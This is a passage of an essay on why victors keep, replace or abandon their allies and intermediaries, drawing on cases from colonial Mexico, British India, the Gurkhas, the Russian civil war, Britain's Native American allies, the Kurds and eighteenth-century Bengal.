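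To test this, they compared the size of the Indigenous population with the share of encomiendas that had passed to the Crown in 158 districts, at up to four dates between 1550 and 1645. They compared each district with itself over time, so fixed features such as terrain cannot explain the result. The loss of about 60 percent of a district's people, a typical large fall, was associated with a rise of 8.4 percentage points in the Crown's share.

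That comparison could still mislead, because abusive encomenderos may themselves have caused deaths. Garfias and Sellars therefore used tree rings, which show when and where heavy rain followed a severe drought. A disease called *cocoliztli*, probably carried by rodents, tended to break out in those conditions, and districts that had them around a known outbreak lost more people than others. When Garfias and Sellars used only the part of the decline that the weather predicted, the same fall in population raised the share under direct rule by 29 points.

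The estimates of 8 and 29 points are far apart, and the second is imprecise, with a margin of error from under 10 points to about 50. Poor population records may have lowered the first estimate. The second may be high because cocoliztli killed many healthy young adults, the people most likely to rebel, so it may not apply to population loss from other causes. The second estimate is also valid only if drought followed by rain had no other effect on how the Crown chose to govern.

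In Yucatán, where the population stayed fairly dense and most people spoke related dialects, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century. There was little mining or good farmland, so the Crown still needed grants of tribute to attract Spanish settlers. Much the same was true of parts of the northern frontier, where the Crown also relied on Tlaxcalan settlers.

The evidence that population loss led to direct rule is stronger than the evidence for why. The effect seems to have been larger where villagers shared a language and lived in fewer towns, which would have made revolt easier to organize, and where mines gave encomenderos other ways to get rich. Several of these estimates are too uncertain to rely on. The study also cannot show whether the Crown imposed direct rule because it no longer needed the encomenderos or because it no longer feared them.

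It also counts grants rather than family fortunes, so a family the Crown forced out looks the same in the data as one that gave up a nearly worthless grant. Many encomenderos had moved into farming and mining, and some joined the new class of great landowners. They could lose the reward the Crown had promised and still end up much richer than people who had never received one.

### Learning to do without an ally

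A victor can also make its intermediaries less useful by finding out what they know. Garfias and Sellars (2021), in *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, studied a new way of refining silver that spread through Mexico from the 1550s. The process used mercury in a known ratio to the silver it produced, and the Crown soon controlled the sale of mercury. Officials could estimate how much silver a district was producing by tracking its mercury, without asking anyone there.

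In the model, a tax collector brings in high revenue only if he works hard and the year is good, so a ruler who sees low revenue cannot tell whether the collector was idle or unlucky. Suppose the ruler also has a separate sign of whether the year was good. If the sign is right half the time, a hard-working collector will still fall short in half of the years that look good. Dismissing him for it would be a poor way to encourage effort, so the ruler does better to keep him on and let him have a generous share of the revenue. If the sign is right 90 percent of the time, a hard-working collector falls short in only 10 percent of the years that look good. The threat of dismissal then encourages effort, and the ruler can pay him less.

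After the new process arrived, the share of encomiendas under direct rule rose by about 15 percentage points more in mining districts than elsewhere. To test whether the Crown took over these districts because silver made them more valuable, Garfias and Sellars looked at cochineal, a valuable red dye whose production the Crown could not observe in the same way. Cochineal booms did not lead to direct rule. The comparison is indirect, since dye and silver differ in many other respects, but it suggests that the Crown's ability to observe production mattered separately from wealth. Over the next two centuries, the Crown also placed new treasuries closer to the mining districts, which made supervision easier still.

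Collaborators sometimes help to make themselves unnecessary by doing their job well. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, found that the groups at first left much of the governing to village chiefs, especially where the chief was powerful compared with the group. The chiefs helped to make the groups acceptable to the villagers. The groups then began to collect more taxes themselves and took over the administration of justice.

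An ally is better protected if its skills are hard to copy and hard to seize. Some evidence for this comes from communities the Spanish conquered, though most of these were not allies. Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha (2022), in *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears*, found that Indigenous settlements in Mexico survived longer and kept more of their people if they had such skills and resources from before the conquest and could use them in global trade. About 13 percent of settlements were larger at the end of the colonial period than at the start.

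Rulers may drop intermediaries when the risk of popular resistance is very high, as well as when it is very low. Broman (2023), in *Indirect rule and mass threat*, noted that researchers had linked direct rule to both conditions, and built a formal model in which either can lead to it. A ruler who fears resistance may not trust an intermediary to prevent it.

Rulers can also misjudge what they are giving up. In the late eighteenth century, the Spanish Crown tightened its control over Mexico again. Garfias and Sellars (2018), in *When State Building Backfires*, argue that this divided local elites from national ones and weakened their efforts to keep the peace. When drought struck decades later, peasants were more likely to revolt where elites were divided, and revolts were more likely to spread.

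### Where colonial powers kept local rulers

In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), John Gerring and his co-authors argue that the more centralized a territory was before a stronger power took charge of it, the more that power tended to rule indirectly, through the existing rulers. They looked for this pattern both in the age of imperialism and within modern countries. It fits the idea that intermediaries survive because they are useful, since a king with tax collectors and judges could supply a whole government, unlike a village with no ruler above it.

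A centralized kingdom was often better able to fight as well as more useful, so a colonial power might have spared its ruler for either reason. The theory also concerns how colonial powers governed, not what they had promised, and many of the rulers who stayed in place had resisted.

In *Continuity or Change?* (2020), Carl Müller-Crepon compared British and French colonies in Africa. He found that seven in ten precolonial states under French rule lost their line of succession, about twice the share under British rule. British officials handed more power to local authorities where centralized institutions already existed, but he found no such pattern in French colonies. He attributed these differences to French administrators' greater resources, their more centralized plan of government and their republican ideology of transforming colonial societies.

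Britain and France did not take their colonies at random, so nobody can tell from this comparison whether a particular kingdom would have survived under the other empire. But it is unlikely that African rulers in French territory were all less capable than those in British territory. More likely, an ally's usefulness depends on what the victor wants to do and how many officials it can afford, neither of which the ally controls.

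Where the British found no suitable ruler, they sometimes created one. *Continuity or Change?*, an African Economic History Network post on the same research, describes the "warrant chiefs" of south-eastern Nigeria, who had little standing of their own and owed their power mainly to the colonial decree that appointed them. After women in the region led large protests against the chiefs and colonial taxation in 1929, the British abandoned the warrant chief system and reorganized local government.

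The British had less need of any one chief, even an established one, where they could work through a council. In *Councils and Indirect Rule in British Africa*, Bolt, Gardner and colleagues (2025) gathered data on nearly 500 local units and found that legally recognized councils with independent powers were widespread.

### The Indian princes

The princes of India show how long usefulness can keep a large group of local rulers in place, and what happened to them when the British left. By 1818, the East India Company, the trading company that governed much of India for Britain, had become the strongest power there. The remaining Indian rulers could no longer declare war or deal with other states without its permission. Treaties limited many of their armies, and some had British troops stationed on their land. Their armed strength is therefore unlikely to explain much of what happened to them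 afterwards.

For a time, loyalty did not protect them either. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, refused to recognize adopted heirs and annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir, a policy called the Doctrine of Lapse. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, counted annexations by present-day district. Of the 34 districts the Company annexed in Dalhousie's time, it took 16 through lapse and 12 on the ground that their rulers governed badly. The second group included Awadh, whose rulers had supported the Company and lent it money for decades.

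In 1857, Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. Historians still disagree about its causes, but many of the soldiers came from Awadh, and its annexation was probably one of their grievances. But many princes helped the British with troops and equipment or protected Europeans in their territory. When the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, Queen Victoria's proclamation stated, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions." The new government also promised to honour existing treaties, and soon agreed to recognize adopted heirs as long as the princes stayed loyal.

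Gratitude may have played a part, but the promise not to annex also covered states that had done little to help. Lord Canning, who governed India during the revolt, compared the loyal states to a breakwater that had held back a storm. The British had learned from the revolt that a ruler they could easily remove might still be worth keeping.

The princes stayed useful to the British for a long time. They governed about 23 percent of India's population in 1911, largely at their own expense, and many paid tribute. They sent soldiers and money in both world wars. As the nationalist movement grew, the British also valued them as a conservative counterweight to it. Iyer records only one later transfer of a district to British India, which the ruler of Gwalior exchanged for other land.

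Iyer mainly studied how British rule affected the areas that the Company annexed. Whether a ruler died without an heir between 1848 and 1856 was largely a matter of chance, so she used these deaths to separate the effects of annexation from the reasons for it. Annexed areas later had fewer schools, health centres and roads. A simpler comparison made them look better at farming, which suggests that the British had picked the best farmland. Iyer does not explain why the British left the other states alone, but her results imply that the princes who lasted until 1858 tended to hold land that the British wanted less, so the British gave up little by rewarding them.

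#### What Britain promised and what India promised

Until it left India in 1947, Britain kept its promise not to annex the princely states, but it then withdrew the protection that went with its treaties. Parliament ended the treaties along with British rule, and Britain's position as overlord, or *paramountcy*, lapsed without passing to India or Pakistan. The princes legally regained the powers they had given up, but they lost their protector just as two much stronger governments took over around them. Lord Mountbatten, the last viceroy, pressed them to join one or the other before independence. Svensson (2016) points out that the lapse of paramountcy coincided with decolonization, partition and the end of princely rule, which left the princes little time to bargain.

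The rulers who joined India at first handed over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. The Indian government then persuaded or pressured them to merge their states into the new country. In 1948 it sent its army into Hyderabad, the largest princely state, whose ruler had refused to join. By 1950 it had absorbed all the states within its borders. In return, it let the former rulers keep their titles and some privileges, and promised them annual payments called *privy purses*, which the constitution guaranteed.

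These promises lasted just over twenty years. In 1970, Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the purses by constitutional amendment and narrowly failed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes by order, but the Supreme Court struck the order down. Gandhi won a large majority in the 1971 election, and that December Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the purses.

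| Promise | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No further annexation (1858) | Britain | Britain kept it until 1947, but deposed some rulers |
| Protection under the treaties | Britain | Britain ended it in 1947 |
| Control of internal affairs (1947) | India | The princes lost it by 1950, many under pressure |
| Privy purses and titles | India | India ended them in 1971 |

India had offered the princes privy purses to get a quick and mostly peaceful merger, and once that was complete they had no comparable service left to offer. The courts and the constitution made the promise to pay them harder to break, though a large enough majority could still change the constitution. Many former princes remained wealthy, and several won elections. But Britain, which had rewarded the princes for ninety years, was unable, or unwilling, to make India do the same.

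### The Gurkhas

Unlike the harkis, Algerians who served the French army until France withdrew, the Gurkhas kept their jobs when Britain left India. The East India Company began enlisting these Nepalese soldiers in 1815, while it was at war with Nepal, and Britain still recruits them. They are another imperfect case because they helped Britain hold India rather than conquer their own country. Gurkha units fought for the British during the 1857 revolt, and Nepal's government also sent troops. Britain later returned some lowland territory to Nepal.

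British officers valued the Gurkhas as fighters and because they had few ties to the people they might have to control. More than 200,000 men from Nepal probably served in the Second World War. In 1947, Britain, India and Nepal agreed that six of the ten Gurkha regiments would go to the Indian Army and four to the British. Both armies kept recruiting Gurkhas, and Britain used its own in Malaya, Borneo, Hong Kong, the Falklands and Afghanistan.

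Steady demand for Gurkhas did not bring them the same terms as British soldiers. The 1947 arrangements tied their basic pay to Indian Army rates. They could usually draw a pension after fifteen years, earlier than most British soldiers, but it was much smaller. The British government justified this by citing the lower cost of living in Nepal, where it expected them to retire. That argument weakened after 1997, when the brigade's main base moved from Hong Kong to Britain and more veterans wanted to live there.

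In 2007, the government let serving Gurkhas, and those who had retired since July 1997, transfer to the ordinary armed forces pension. Service before that date generally counted for less, and men who had retired earlier stayed in the old scheme. Veterans challenged these rules and lost, most recently in 2016, when the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the government had adequate reasons for the difference. The government did, however, let all former Gurkhas with at least four years' service settle in Britain, after a court ruling in 2008, a public campaign and a defeat in the House of Commons in 2009.

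The Gurkhas would mostly count as rewarded, because Britain broadly paid what the original terms set out. The veterans complain that men serving beside them received much more for the same work, but the definition used here does not cover that comparison. These improvements came when the brigade was far smaller than it had been in the 1960s. Usefulness helps to explain why Britain still employed Gurkhas, but changes in where they lived, court cases and public sympathy probably explain more about their better terms.

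Gurkhas have had little bargaining power because thousands of young men apply for a few hundred places each year, so the army can easily replace anyone who refuses its terms. Nepal's government can withhold all recruits, but even that may not give it enough leverage. In 2022, India introduced four-year enlistments after which most soldiers would leave without a pension. Nepal responded by halting recruitment to the Indian Army, but India has many other recruits and went ahead with the scheme.

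### The office and the person who holds it

A conqueror can need a group of allies and still replace individual members. After 1858, the British stopped annexing princely states but kept the right to intervene when they judged that a prince was ruling badly. They still needed princes, but they could usually find a replacement in the same family. They often removed a ruler and installed his son, brother, cousin or adopted heir. Iyer reports that under Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, fifteen rulers either had to abdicate or temporarily lost their powers.

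A ruler's security depends on how much more he is worth to the victor than the next candidate. Suppose that a state is worth 60 a year to the victor under its present prince, 58 under his cousin and 20 under British officials. The victor would lose 40 by abolishing the throne but only 2 by giving it to the cousin, so the prince has almost no bargaining power even though the victor has good reason to keep the throne. Similarly, a dynasty of chiefs in Müller-Crepon's data can survive even if the colonial government has deposed several of its members.

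An ally can try to become personally hard to replace. Skill is one way to do this, and it sometimes lets a person change employers. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. Bührer and colleagues describe how he also condemned the East India Company's corruption and the harm it was doing to Bengal. He doubted that the British would ever understand Indian government, and their ignorance of it was part of what made men like him valuable.

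A personal following can also make an ally useful, but it can make him look dangerous too, as it did with Wu Sangui. Most allies have little of either advantage. The East India Company put Mir Jafar on the throne of Bengal in 1757, and when it wanted more from the ruler three years later, it replaced him with his son-in-law.

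## Rivals of the victor and rivals of the ally

Competition can protect an ally or ruin it, depending on who is competing. A victor that still has a *rival*, meaning an enemy to beat, needs its ally's help and has to worry that the ally will change sides. But if the ally has *competitors*, meaning others who could take over its role, the victor can easily replace it.

Suppose that a would-be victor has a strength of 10, its rival 9 and its ally 3. Together, the partners lead the rival by 13 to 9. If the ally goes home, the lead shrinks to 10 against 9, and if the ally joins the rival, the victor trails by 10 to 12. Driving the ally away could therefore turn a lead of 4 into a deficit of 2, a swing of twice the ally's strength. Once the rival is beaten, the ally has nobody to join and has only its own strength of 3 against the victor's 10. U and F in the ledger then fall together, although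 the ally's strength has not changed.

If a victor's rivals protect its allies, the victor should seldom turn on an ally during a war but often do so soon after it. An ally's competitors can appear at any time, so the victor should replace the ally whenever one of them makes a better offer, in war or peace. A victor without rivals may abolish the ally's position because it is no longer useful, whereas a victor with a choice of candidates should keep the position and change who holds it.

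### Makhno and the defeat of Wrangel

Nestor Makhno led a peasant army in south-eastern Ukraine whose anarchism was incompatible with Bolshevik rule. In the autumn of 1920, the Bolsheviks were at war with Poland, and Pyotr Wrangel was advancing north from Crimea with the last large army of the Whites, the Bolsheviks' main opponents in the Russian civil war.

Wrangel also wanted Makhno's help. In an article of 14 October, reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Southern Front* (1920), Leon Trotsky, who ran the Red Army, wrote that Makhno's men publicly hanged Wrangel's envoys and then offered to fight Wrangel alongside the Red Army, which accepted on certain conditions. Hanging the envoys may have helped persuade the Bolsheviks that Makhno was sincere. It also made it harder for him to threaten to join Wrangel later.

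Under the agreement, Makhno's army took orders from the Red command but kept its internal organization. The Bolsheviks promised to free imprisoned anarchists and let them publish and stand for election to the soviets, the councils that formed the basis of the new state. They postponed deciding on another clause, which would have given Makhno's region self-government.

Makhno's troops helped the Red Army break into Crimea, and Wrangel's last ships left on 16 November. A week later, the Red commander, Mikhail Frunze, ordered Makhno's army to merge into his own. On 26 November, the Red Army attacked Makhno's headquarters and his troops in Crimea, while the police arrested anarchists in Kharkiv. Makhno escaped and fought on until August 1921, when he crossed into Romania with a few dozen followers.

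The anarchist writer Voline, whom the Bolsheviks had released under the agreement and then rearrested, argued that they had planned the attack well in advance. He cited two plots to assassinate Makhno that the Makhnovists said they had uncovered in October and November. He also pointed out that the Bolsheviks had their accusations ready for the press while Makhno's soldiers were still fighting in Crimea. Voline was a partisan of the movement, and an army can draw up plans against an ally without having decided to use them. But ten days is a short time to discover a new danger, choose a response and move troops into place across southern Ukraine.

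The Bolsheviks had broken with Makhno twice before. The second break, in January 1920, also fits the prediction, because they had driven the Whites out of most of Ukraine by the time they outlawed him for refusing to take his army to the Polish front. The first break, in June 1919, does not fit. The Bolsheviks outlawed Makhno just as another White army, under Anton Denikin, was breaking through a front that Makhno's men were helping to hold, so the presence of a dangerous rival did not protect him. The Bolsheviks may have underestimated Denikin, or feared Makhno's independence more than they valued his help.

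### The Left Socialist Revolutionaries

The Bolsheviks' coalition with the Left Socialist Revolutionaries (Left SRs) also ended while the rivals were still dangerous. The Left SRs had split from Russia's main peasant party in 1917 and took many of its soldiers, sailors and radical peasants. The Bolsheviks were strong in the cities and needed partners who could represent the countryside.

Before joining the government, the Left SRs bargained hard and won more peasant seats on the soviets' Central Executive Committee, which served as a kind of parliament (Cinnella, 1997, *The Tragedy of the Russian Revolution*). Under rules adopted in November 1917, the government had to submit all important laws to this committee, and each minister had to answer to it every week. Only emergency measures against enemies of the revolution could take effect at once. The Left SRs then accepted the ministry of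 agriculture and, later, some others.

The Left SRs therefore received a real share of power, although they distrusted the Bolsheviks and objected to press closures and political arrests. According to a Times Higher Education review of *Inside Lenin's Government*, the historian Lara Douds argues that the Left SRs ended the coalition themselves because they could not accept the harsh peace the Bolsheviks signed with Germany at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918. Many other scholars have thought the coalition was bound to fail because Lenin could not share power.

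The Left SRs resigned as ministers but kept their seats in the soviets and their posts in the Cheka, the political police. Over the following months, they opposed the Bolsheviks' seizure of grain from peasants. On 6 July, two Left SRs killed the German ambassador, Count Mirbach, on the orders of their party's central committee. A Cheka detachment under a Left SR commander took several Bolshevik leaders prisoner and briefly held the telegraph office.

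Izvestiia's *Assassination of the German Ambassador* (1918) printed statements from both parties. The Left SRs called on workers and soldiers to rise against German imperialism and accused the Bolsheviks of obeying German orders. The Bolsheviks accused the Left SRs of trying to seize power and drag an exhausted country back into war. Historians still dispute how far the Left SRs meant to go. Cambridge University Library's *6 July* argues that they expected the killing to set off events that would remove the Bolsheviks. The Russian news outlet The Insider says their forces stopped a few hundred metres from a lightly guarded Kremlin because they had no leader to direct them. If so, they either did not want to take the government by force or were too disorganised to do it.

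The Bolsheviks put down the rising within about a day. They arrested the Left SR delegates to the Congress of Soviets, then meeting in Moscow, shot some Cheka men who had taken part, and drove the party out of the soviets. Members who condemned the rising could often keep their positions. The Bolsheviks even pardoned one of the assassins, Yakov Blumkin, the following year and took him back into the security service.

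The Bolsheviks had not yet won when all this happened. Czech and Slovak troops had risen against them along the Trans-Siberian Railway in May, an opposition government had formed on the Volga in June, and the civil war would continue for more than two years. If having rivals made a victor keep its allies, the Bolsheviks should have been trying hard to keep this one.

This was probably because the two parties disagreed about which enemy to fight. Germany was strong enough to destroy the Bolshevik government, and the Bolsheviks had given up territory to make peace with it. An ally that wanted to restart the war put that peace at risk, and the more the Bolsheviks feared Germany, the less they could tolerate such an ally. A victor's fear of a powerful rival protects an ally only if the victor wants to fight the rival and the ally is willing to help.

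### Britain's Native American allies

A rivalry can also end in a negotiated peace that leaves the rival intact. The ally is then worse off than if its side had won, because the rival may insist on terms that harm the ally. This happened twice to Britain's Native American allies.

During the American War of Independence, many Native nations in the interior fought on Britain's side to keep settlers off their land, including most of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, such as the Mohawk under Joseph Brant. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain gave up to the United States its claim to everything south of the Great Lakes and east of the Mississippi, except Florida, which went to Spain. The treaty did not mention Britain's Native allies, although the territory included many of their homelands.

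In 1784, the governor of Quebec granted the Haudenosaunee who had fought for Britain a long strip of land on the Grand River, in what is now Ontario. On the two-date coding, they received partial compensation within a year or so, but their descendants hold only about a twentieth of the grant today.

Britain also kept several forts on the American side of the new border and continued to supply Native nations in the region. It still wanted their furs, and their help if war returned. But in 1794, when American troops defeated a Native confederacy at Fallen Timbers, near Lake Erie, the commander of a nearby British fort refused to let the retreating warriors in. Britain was by then at war with France and did not want another war with the United States. Later that year it agreed to hand over the forts.

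When war came again in 1812, Britain needed the same allies to defend Canada. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh brought a large confederacy to Britain's side and died fighting in 1813. At the peace talks in Ghent the next year, British negotiators demanded a separate Native territory between Canada and the United States and at first refused to make peace without one. The Americans would not agree, and Britain dropped the demand.

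Britain was readier to give up its allies in North America partly because it faced a new danger in Europe, where they could do nothing to help. EBSCO's *Treaty of Ghent* notes that the British were quarrelling with their recent allies at the Congress of Vienna and for a time feared a new war with Russia. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, thought friendship with the United States was worth more than continued hostility.

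#### The restoration clause

Britain obtained a promise instead of a territory. In Article 9 of the treaty, as reproduced in Infoplease's *Treaty of Ghent*, the United States agreed to end its wars with Native nations and restore the "possessions, rights, and privileges" they had held in 1811, provided those nations also stopped fighting. Britain made a matching promise.

As written, the clause would have reversed the losses of the war. According to the National Park Service, the American government largely ignored it, and Britain showed little interest in enforcing it.

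The drafting of the ninth article made it easy to ignore. It drew no boundary, named no penalty and set up no commission, although other articles of the treaty set up commissions to settle disputed stretches of the border between the United States and Canada. The Native nations had not signed the treaty, so only Britain could complain about a breach. Britain also gave up its easiest way to pressure the Americans when it returned the forts it had captured around the Great Lakes.

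The Creek of the south-east tested the clause first. In August 1814, after defeating a Creek faction known as the Red Sticks, General Andrew Jackson made the Creek nation sign away about 23 million acres in what is now Alabama and Georgia. WorldHistory.us' *The Effects of the War of 1812 on Native American Peoples* reports that President James Madison ordered Jackson to return the land once the Treaty of Ghent was in force. Jackson did not, and the government did not make him. One argument in his favour was that the clause covered only nations still at war when the United States ratified the treaty, and that the Creek had already made peace. A British officer in Florida had told the Red Sticks they would get their land back, and he took one of their leaders to London to ask for help, but the British government declined to commit itself.

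Most of the Creek leaders who signed the land away had fought on Jackson's side. He took their land less than five months after the battle that defeated the Red Sticks, making them one of the clearest cases of allies losing out once the enemy was beaten.

### The Kurds

#### Algiers, 1975

In the early 1970s, Mustafa Barzani led a Kurdish revolt in northern Iraq with weapons, supplies and artillery support from Iran. The United States and Israel also helped. The shah of Iran was in dispute with Iraq over the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway along part of their border. A US congressional committee later concluded that the shah and the American officials involved had wanted the Kurds to keep fighting and drain Iraq's resources but not to win, and that they had not told the Kurds this.

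On 6 March 1975, Iran and Iraq reached an agreement in Algiers. Iraq accepted a border down the middle of the main channel, as the shah had asked, and both countries agreed to stop infiltration across the border. Iran stopped supporting the Kurds almost immediately. Their revolt collapsed before the end of the month, and more than 100,000 people fled to Iran.

In this case the Kurds' success in the field did not make them safer, because the more the revolt hurt Iraq, the more Iraq would concede to Iran to end it. An ally that serves mainly to put pressure on a rival can expect to be given up in a settlement with that rival, and fighting well may only increase what its patron gains by abandoning it.

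#### The American pullback of 2019

The United States armed and supported the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led army, against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Syria and Iraq. In March 2019, the SDF captured the group's last territory in Syria. On 6 October, after Presidents Trump and Erdoğan spoke by phone, the White House announced that American troops would move out of the way of a Turkish operation in northern Syria. Turkey invaded three days later. It regards the SDF as an arm of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought a long insurgency inside Turkey.

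The pullback came a little over six months after the victory, which fits the prediction fairly well. But the Islamic State still existed after losing its territory. The SDF guarded thousands of its captured fighters, and some American troops soon returned to eastern Syria to work with the SDF. The partnership lasted another six years. This made little difference to the people of the border strip. KurdPress' *SDF Integration into Damascus Structure Reaches Final Stages* reports that thousands of Kurdish families from the town of Ras al-Ayn (Sere Kaniye in Kurdish) were still living in camps in 2026. When the first of them tried to go home that summer, attackers struck their convoy and the returns stopped.

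The United States also had not clearly broken a promise. American officials had publicly described the partnership as temporary and had never offered to guarantee Kurdish self-rule. Under the definition used here, the SDF counts as abandoned to its enemies but not as denied an agreed reward.

#### Dissolution, 2025–26

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fell in December 2024 to rebels under Ahmad al-Sharaa, who became interim president. In March 2025, al-Sharaa and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed to merge the Kurdish administration and its army into the state by the end of the year. They could not agree on how to carry out the merger. Abdi wanted a decentralized Syria, and the new government refused.

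In November 2025, al-Sharaa's government joined the international coalition against the Islamic State. The group remained a threat, but the SDF now had a competitor as the United States' partner in fighting it in Syria. Unlike the SDF, the new partner governed the country, was on good terms with Turkey and did not need American protection from it.

Fighting broke out in Aleppo on 6 January 2026, and within weeks a government offensive had taken most of the SDF's territory. AP's *Syria's Kurdish-led force and the Damascus government reach a new agreement* (2026) noted that the United States had moved closer to Damascus and did not intervene militarily, though it pressed both sides to make a deal. Kurdistan24's *SDF Chief Sits Down with Al-Sharaa* traces the steps that followed. On 16 January, al-Sharaa issued a decree recognizing Kurdish as a national language and promising cultural rights.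 A ceasefire on 18 January gave the government the border crossings and the oil and gas fields but broke down within a day. The two sides reached a more durable agreement on 29 January.

Kurdish leaders did receive some government posts. A Kurdish politician became governor of Hasakah province in February, and Sipan Hamo, a senior SDF commander, received a high defence ministry post in March. On 25 August, Abdi announced that the SDF no longer existed (Abdalla, 2026, *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF is dissolved as fighters join state forces*). Al-Sharaa made him an adviser the same month.

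The gains for everyone else are less certain. Aldroubi (2026), in *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved*, wrote days before the dissolution that the constitution still did not protect Kurdish rights. By November, according to KurdPress' *Turkey calls for accelerating the process of integrating the Syrian Democratic Forces*, about 6,000 former SDF fighters had joined four army brigades in Kurdish areas. The government had agreed to three hours a week of teaching in Kurdish and had accepted 800 women from the SDF's all-female units into interior ministry battalions, but several hundred others were still waiting to learn what would happen to them. The Kurds have lost their self-government but kept their commanders and some of their soldiers, and it is too early to code the case with confidence.

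The table sets each break beside the state of the rivalry at the time.

| Ally and its partner | State of the rivalry | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Left SRs and the Bolsheviks, 1918 | Civil war spreading | During the war |
| Makhno and the Bolsheviks, 1919 | Denikin advancing | During the war |
| Makhno and the Bolsheviks, 1920 | Wrangel left on 16 November | Ten days later |
| Native nations and Britain, 1783 | Ended by treaty | In the same treaty |
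| Native nations and Britain, 1814 | Ended by treaty | Over the next few years, as the clause lapsed |
| Iraqi Kurds and Iran, 1975 | Settled on 6 March | Almost immediately |
| SDF and the United States, 2019 | Islamic State lost its territory in March | Between six and seven months later |
| SDF and the United States, 2026 | Islamic State weakened but active | About two months after a competitor appeared |

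Most of the breaks came when a rivalry ended or within months of its end. The table leaves out allies who came through the end of a rivalry unharmed, so it doesn't show that such an end usually brings a break. Some victors also wait a long time. The Qing dynasty moved against Wu Sangui eleven years after he killed its last serious Ming rival.

### Competitors for the throne of Bengal

The Syrian Democratic Forces lost their American backing when a competitor appeared. In Bengal, the East India Company had several candidates for the same throne and repeatedly replaced the ruler.

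In 1757, the Company's officers conspired with courtiers and bankers against the ruler, or *nawab*, of Bengal, Siraj-ud-Daula. Mir Jafar, one of his commanders, agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne. Robert Clive's small army won at Plassey that June, and Mir Jafar became nawab. He had promised the Company and its officers far more money than he turned out to have, and soon fell behind on the payments.

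Clive left for England in early 1760. That autumn, his successor and the Company's council in Calcutta turned to Mir Jafar's son-in-law, Mir Qasim. He offered the Company the revenue of three rich districts and offered members of the council large private gifts, which a parliamentary inquiry later valued at around £200,000. In October, the Company's troops surrounded Mir Jafar's palace. He gave up the throne and retired to Calcutta with an allowance.

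The Company dropped Mir Jafar when someone made it a better offer, without waiting until it was secure from its rivals. The French still held Pondicherry, their main base in India, and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, was fighting to recover neighbouring Bihar.

Suppose the nawab pays the Company 40 a year, a competitor offers 55, and changing rulers costs the equivalent of 10 a year. The Company would gain 5 a year by replacing him. The nawab could keep his throne by offering a little more than 45, but the competitor could then raise his bid. If both men could govern equally well, the bidding would go on until the throne was barely worth having. The sitting ruler is also at a disadvantage because the Company knows how much he has actually paid and can only guess what the newcomer would pay.

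The Company's officials had a personal reason to replace a nawab, since they received presents only when a new one took the throne. They could profit from the change even if the Company lost by it, as it probably did in 1763.

Mir Qasim paid most of what he had promised. He also moved his capital further from Calcutta and trained a modern army. Company men trading on their own account claimed exemption from internal customs duties, which let them undercut local merchants. Unable to stop them, he abolished the duties for everyone. The council would not accept losing this advantage, and the quarrel led to war.

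In July 1763, the Company declared Mir Jafar nawab again. He was old and ill, and had done nothing to become more capable or better armed. But the Company now had a rival in Bengal and needed a ruler with a claim to the throne and some following among the nobles. Mir Jafar agreed to tighter limits on his army and to make large new payments. An ally displaced by a competitor may therefore recover his position if the victor has left him alive and is at war again. Mir Jafar died in 1765, and the Company chose a teenage son to succeed him. Later that year, it obtained the right to collect Bengal's revenue itself, and the nawabs mattered little from then on.

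#### The false treaty

Amir Chand, a rich Calcutta merchant whom the British called Omichund, was one of the conspirators of 1757. He had carried messages between the Company and the nawab's court. Shortly before the battle, he demanded a large share of the nawab's treasure and threatened to reveal the plot if he did not get it.

Clive had two versions of the treaty with Mir Jafar drawn up, a real one on white paper that did not mention Omichund and a false one on red paper that promised him his money. Admiral Charles Watson, who commanded the British fleet, would not sign the false version, so Clive had someone else add Watson's name. After the victory, Clive's colleagues told Omichund that the red treaty was a trick and that he would get nothing. Clive later defended the trick before a parliamentary committee and said he would do it again.

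Clive never intended to pay Omichund, unlike the victors in Fearon's problem, who may mean their promises when they make them but later gain by breaking them. Omichund's only hold over the conspirators was a secret that would be worthless once the plot succeeded. He had no soldiers, and the Company had other merchants and go-betweens to work with afterwards. A man in that position needs payment in advance or a third party to hold the money, but Omichund settled for a signed agreement.

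He had also threatened to expose people who would probably have died if he had done so. That gave them a motive for deceiving him besides saving the money. Mir Jafar, whom they still needed, did get his throne.

### European wars and Indian landowners

In the cases so far, a war against a rival has mostly helped an ally while it lasted. Lee (2017), in *Redistributive Colonialism*, found nearly the opposite in India. He compared the present-day wealth of castes that had owned land before colonial rule with that of castes that had not, and asked whether the gap depended on what was happening in Europe when the British annexed each area.

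The old landed castes are still richer than other groups in areas that Britain annexed while Europe was at peace, but they are poorer in areas it annexed during a European war. The wars made little difference to the wealth of castes that had not owned land. The landed castes also kept their lead in areas that the British left under Indian princes.

The design relies on annexations coinciding with European wars by chance. Governments in Europe decided when those wars began and ended, while annexations tended to follow local events in India. Lee found no correlation between European wars and either annexation or fighting in India, and the areas annexed in wartime resembled the others in their geography and social make-up. The British therefore seem unlikely to have taken a different kind of territory when they were at war in Europe.

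Lee's explanation is that war made colonial officials feel less secure, so they were more suspicious of the people best placed to lead a revolt. War also left them short of money, which gave them a reason to tax the old elite heavily and hire from other groups. In peacetime, officials found it easier to leave the existing elite in place and use its members to staff their administration. Choices made at annexation were hard to reverse, because officials who removed one set of landowners created another with an interest in keeping the land.

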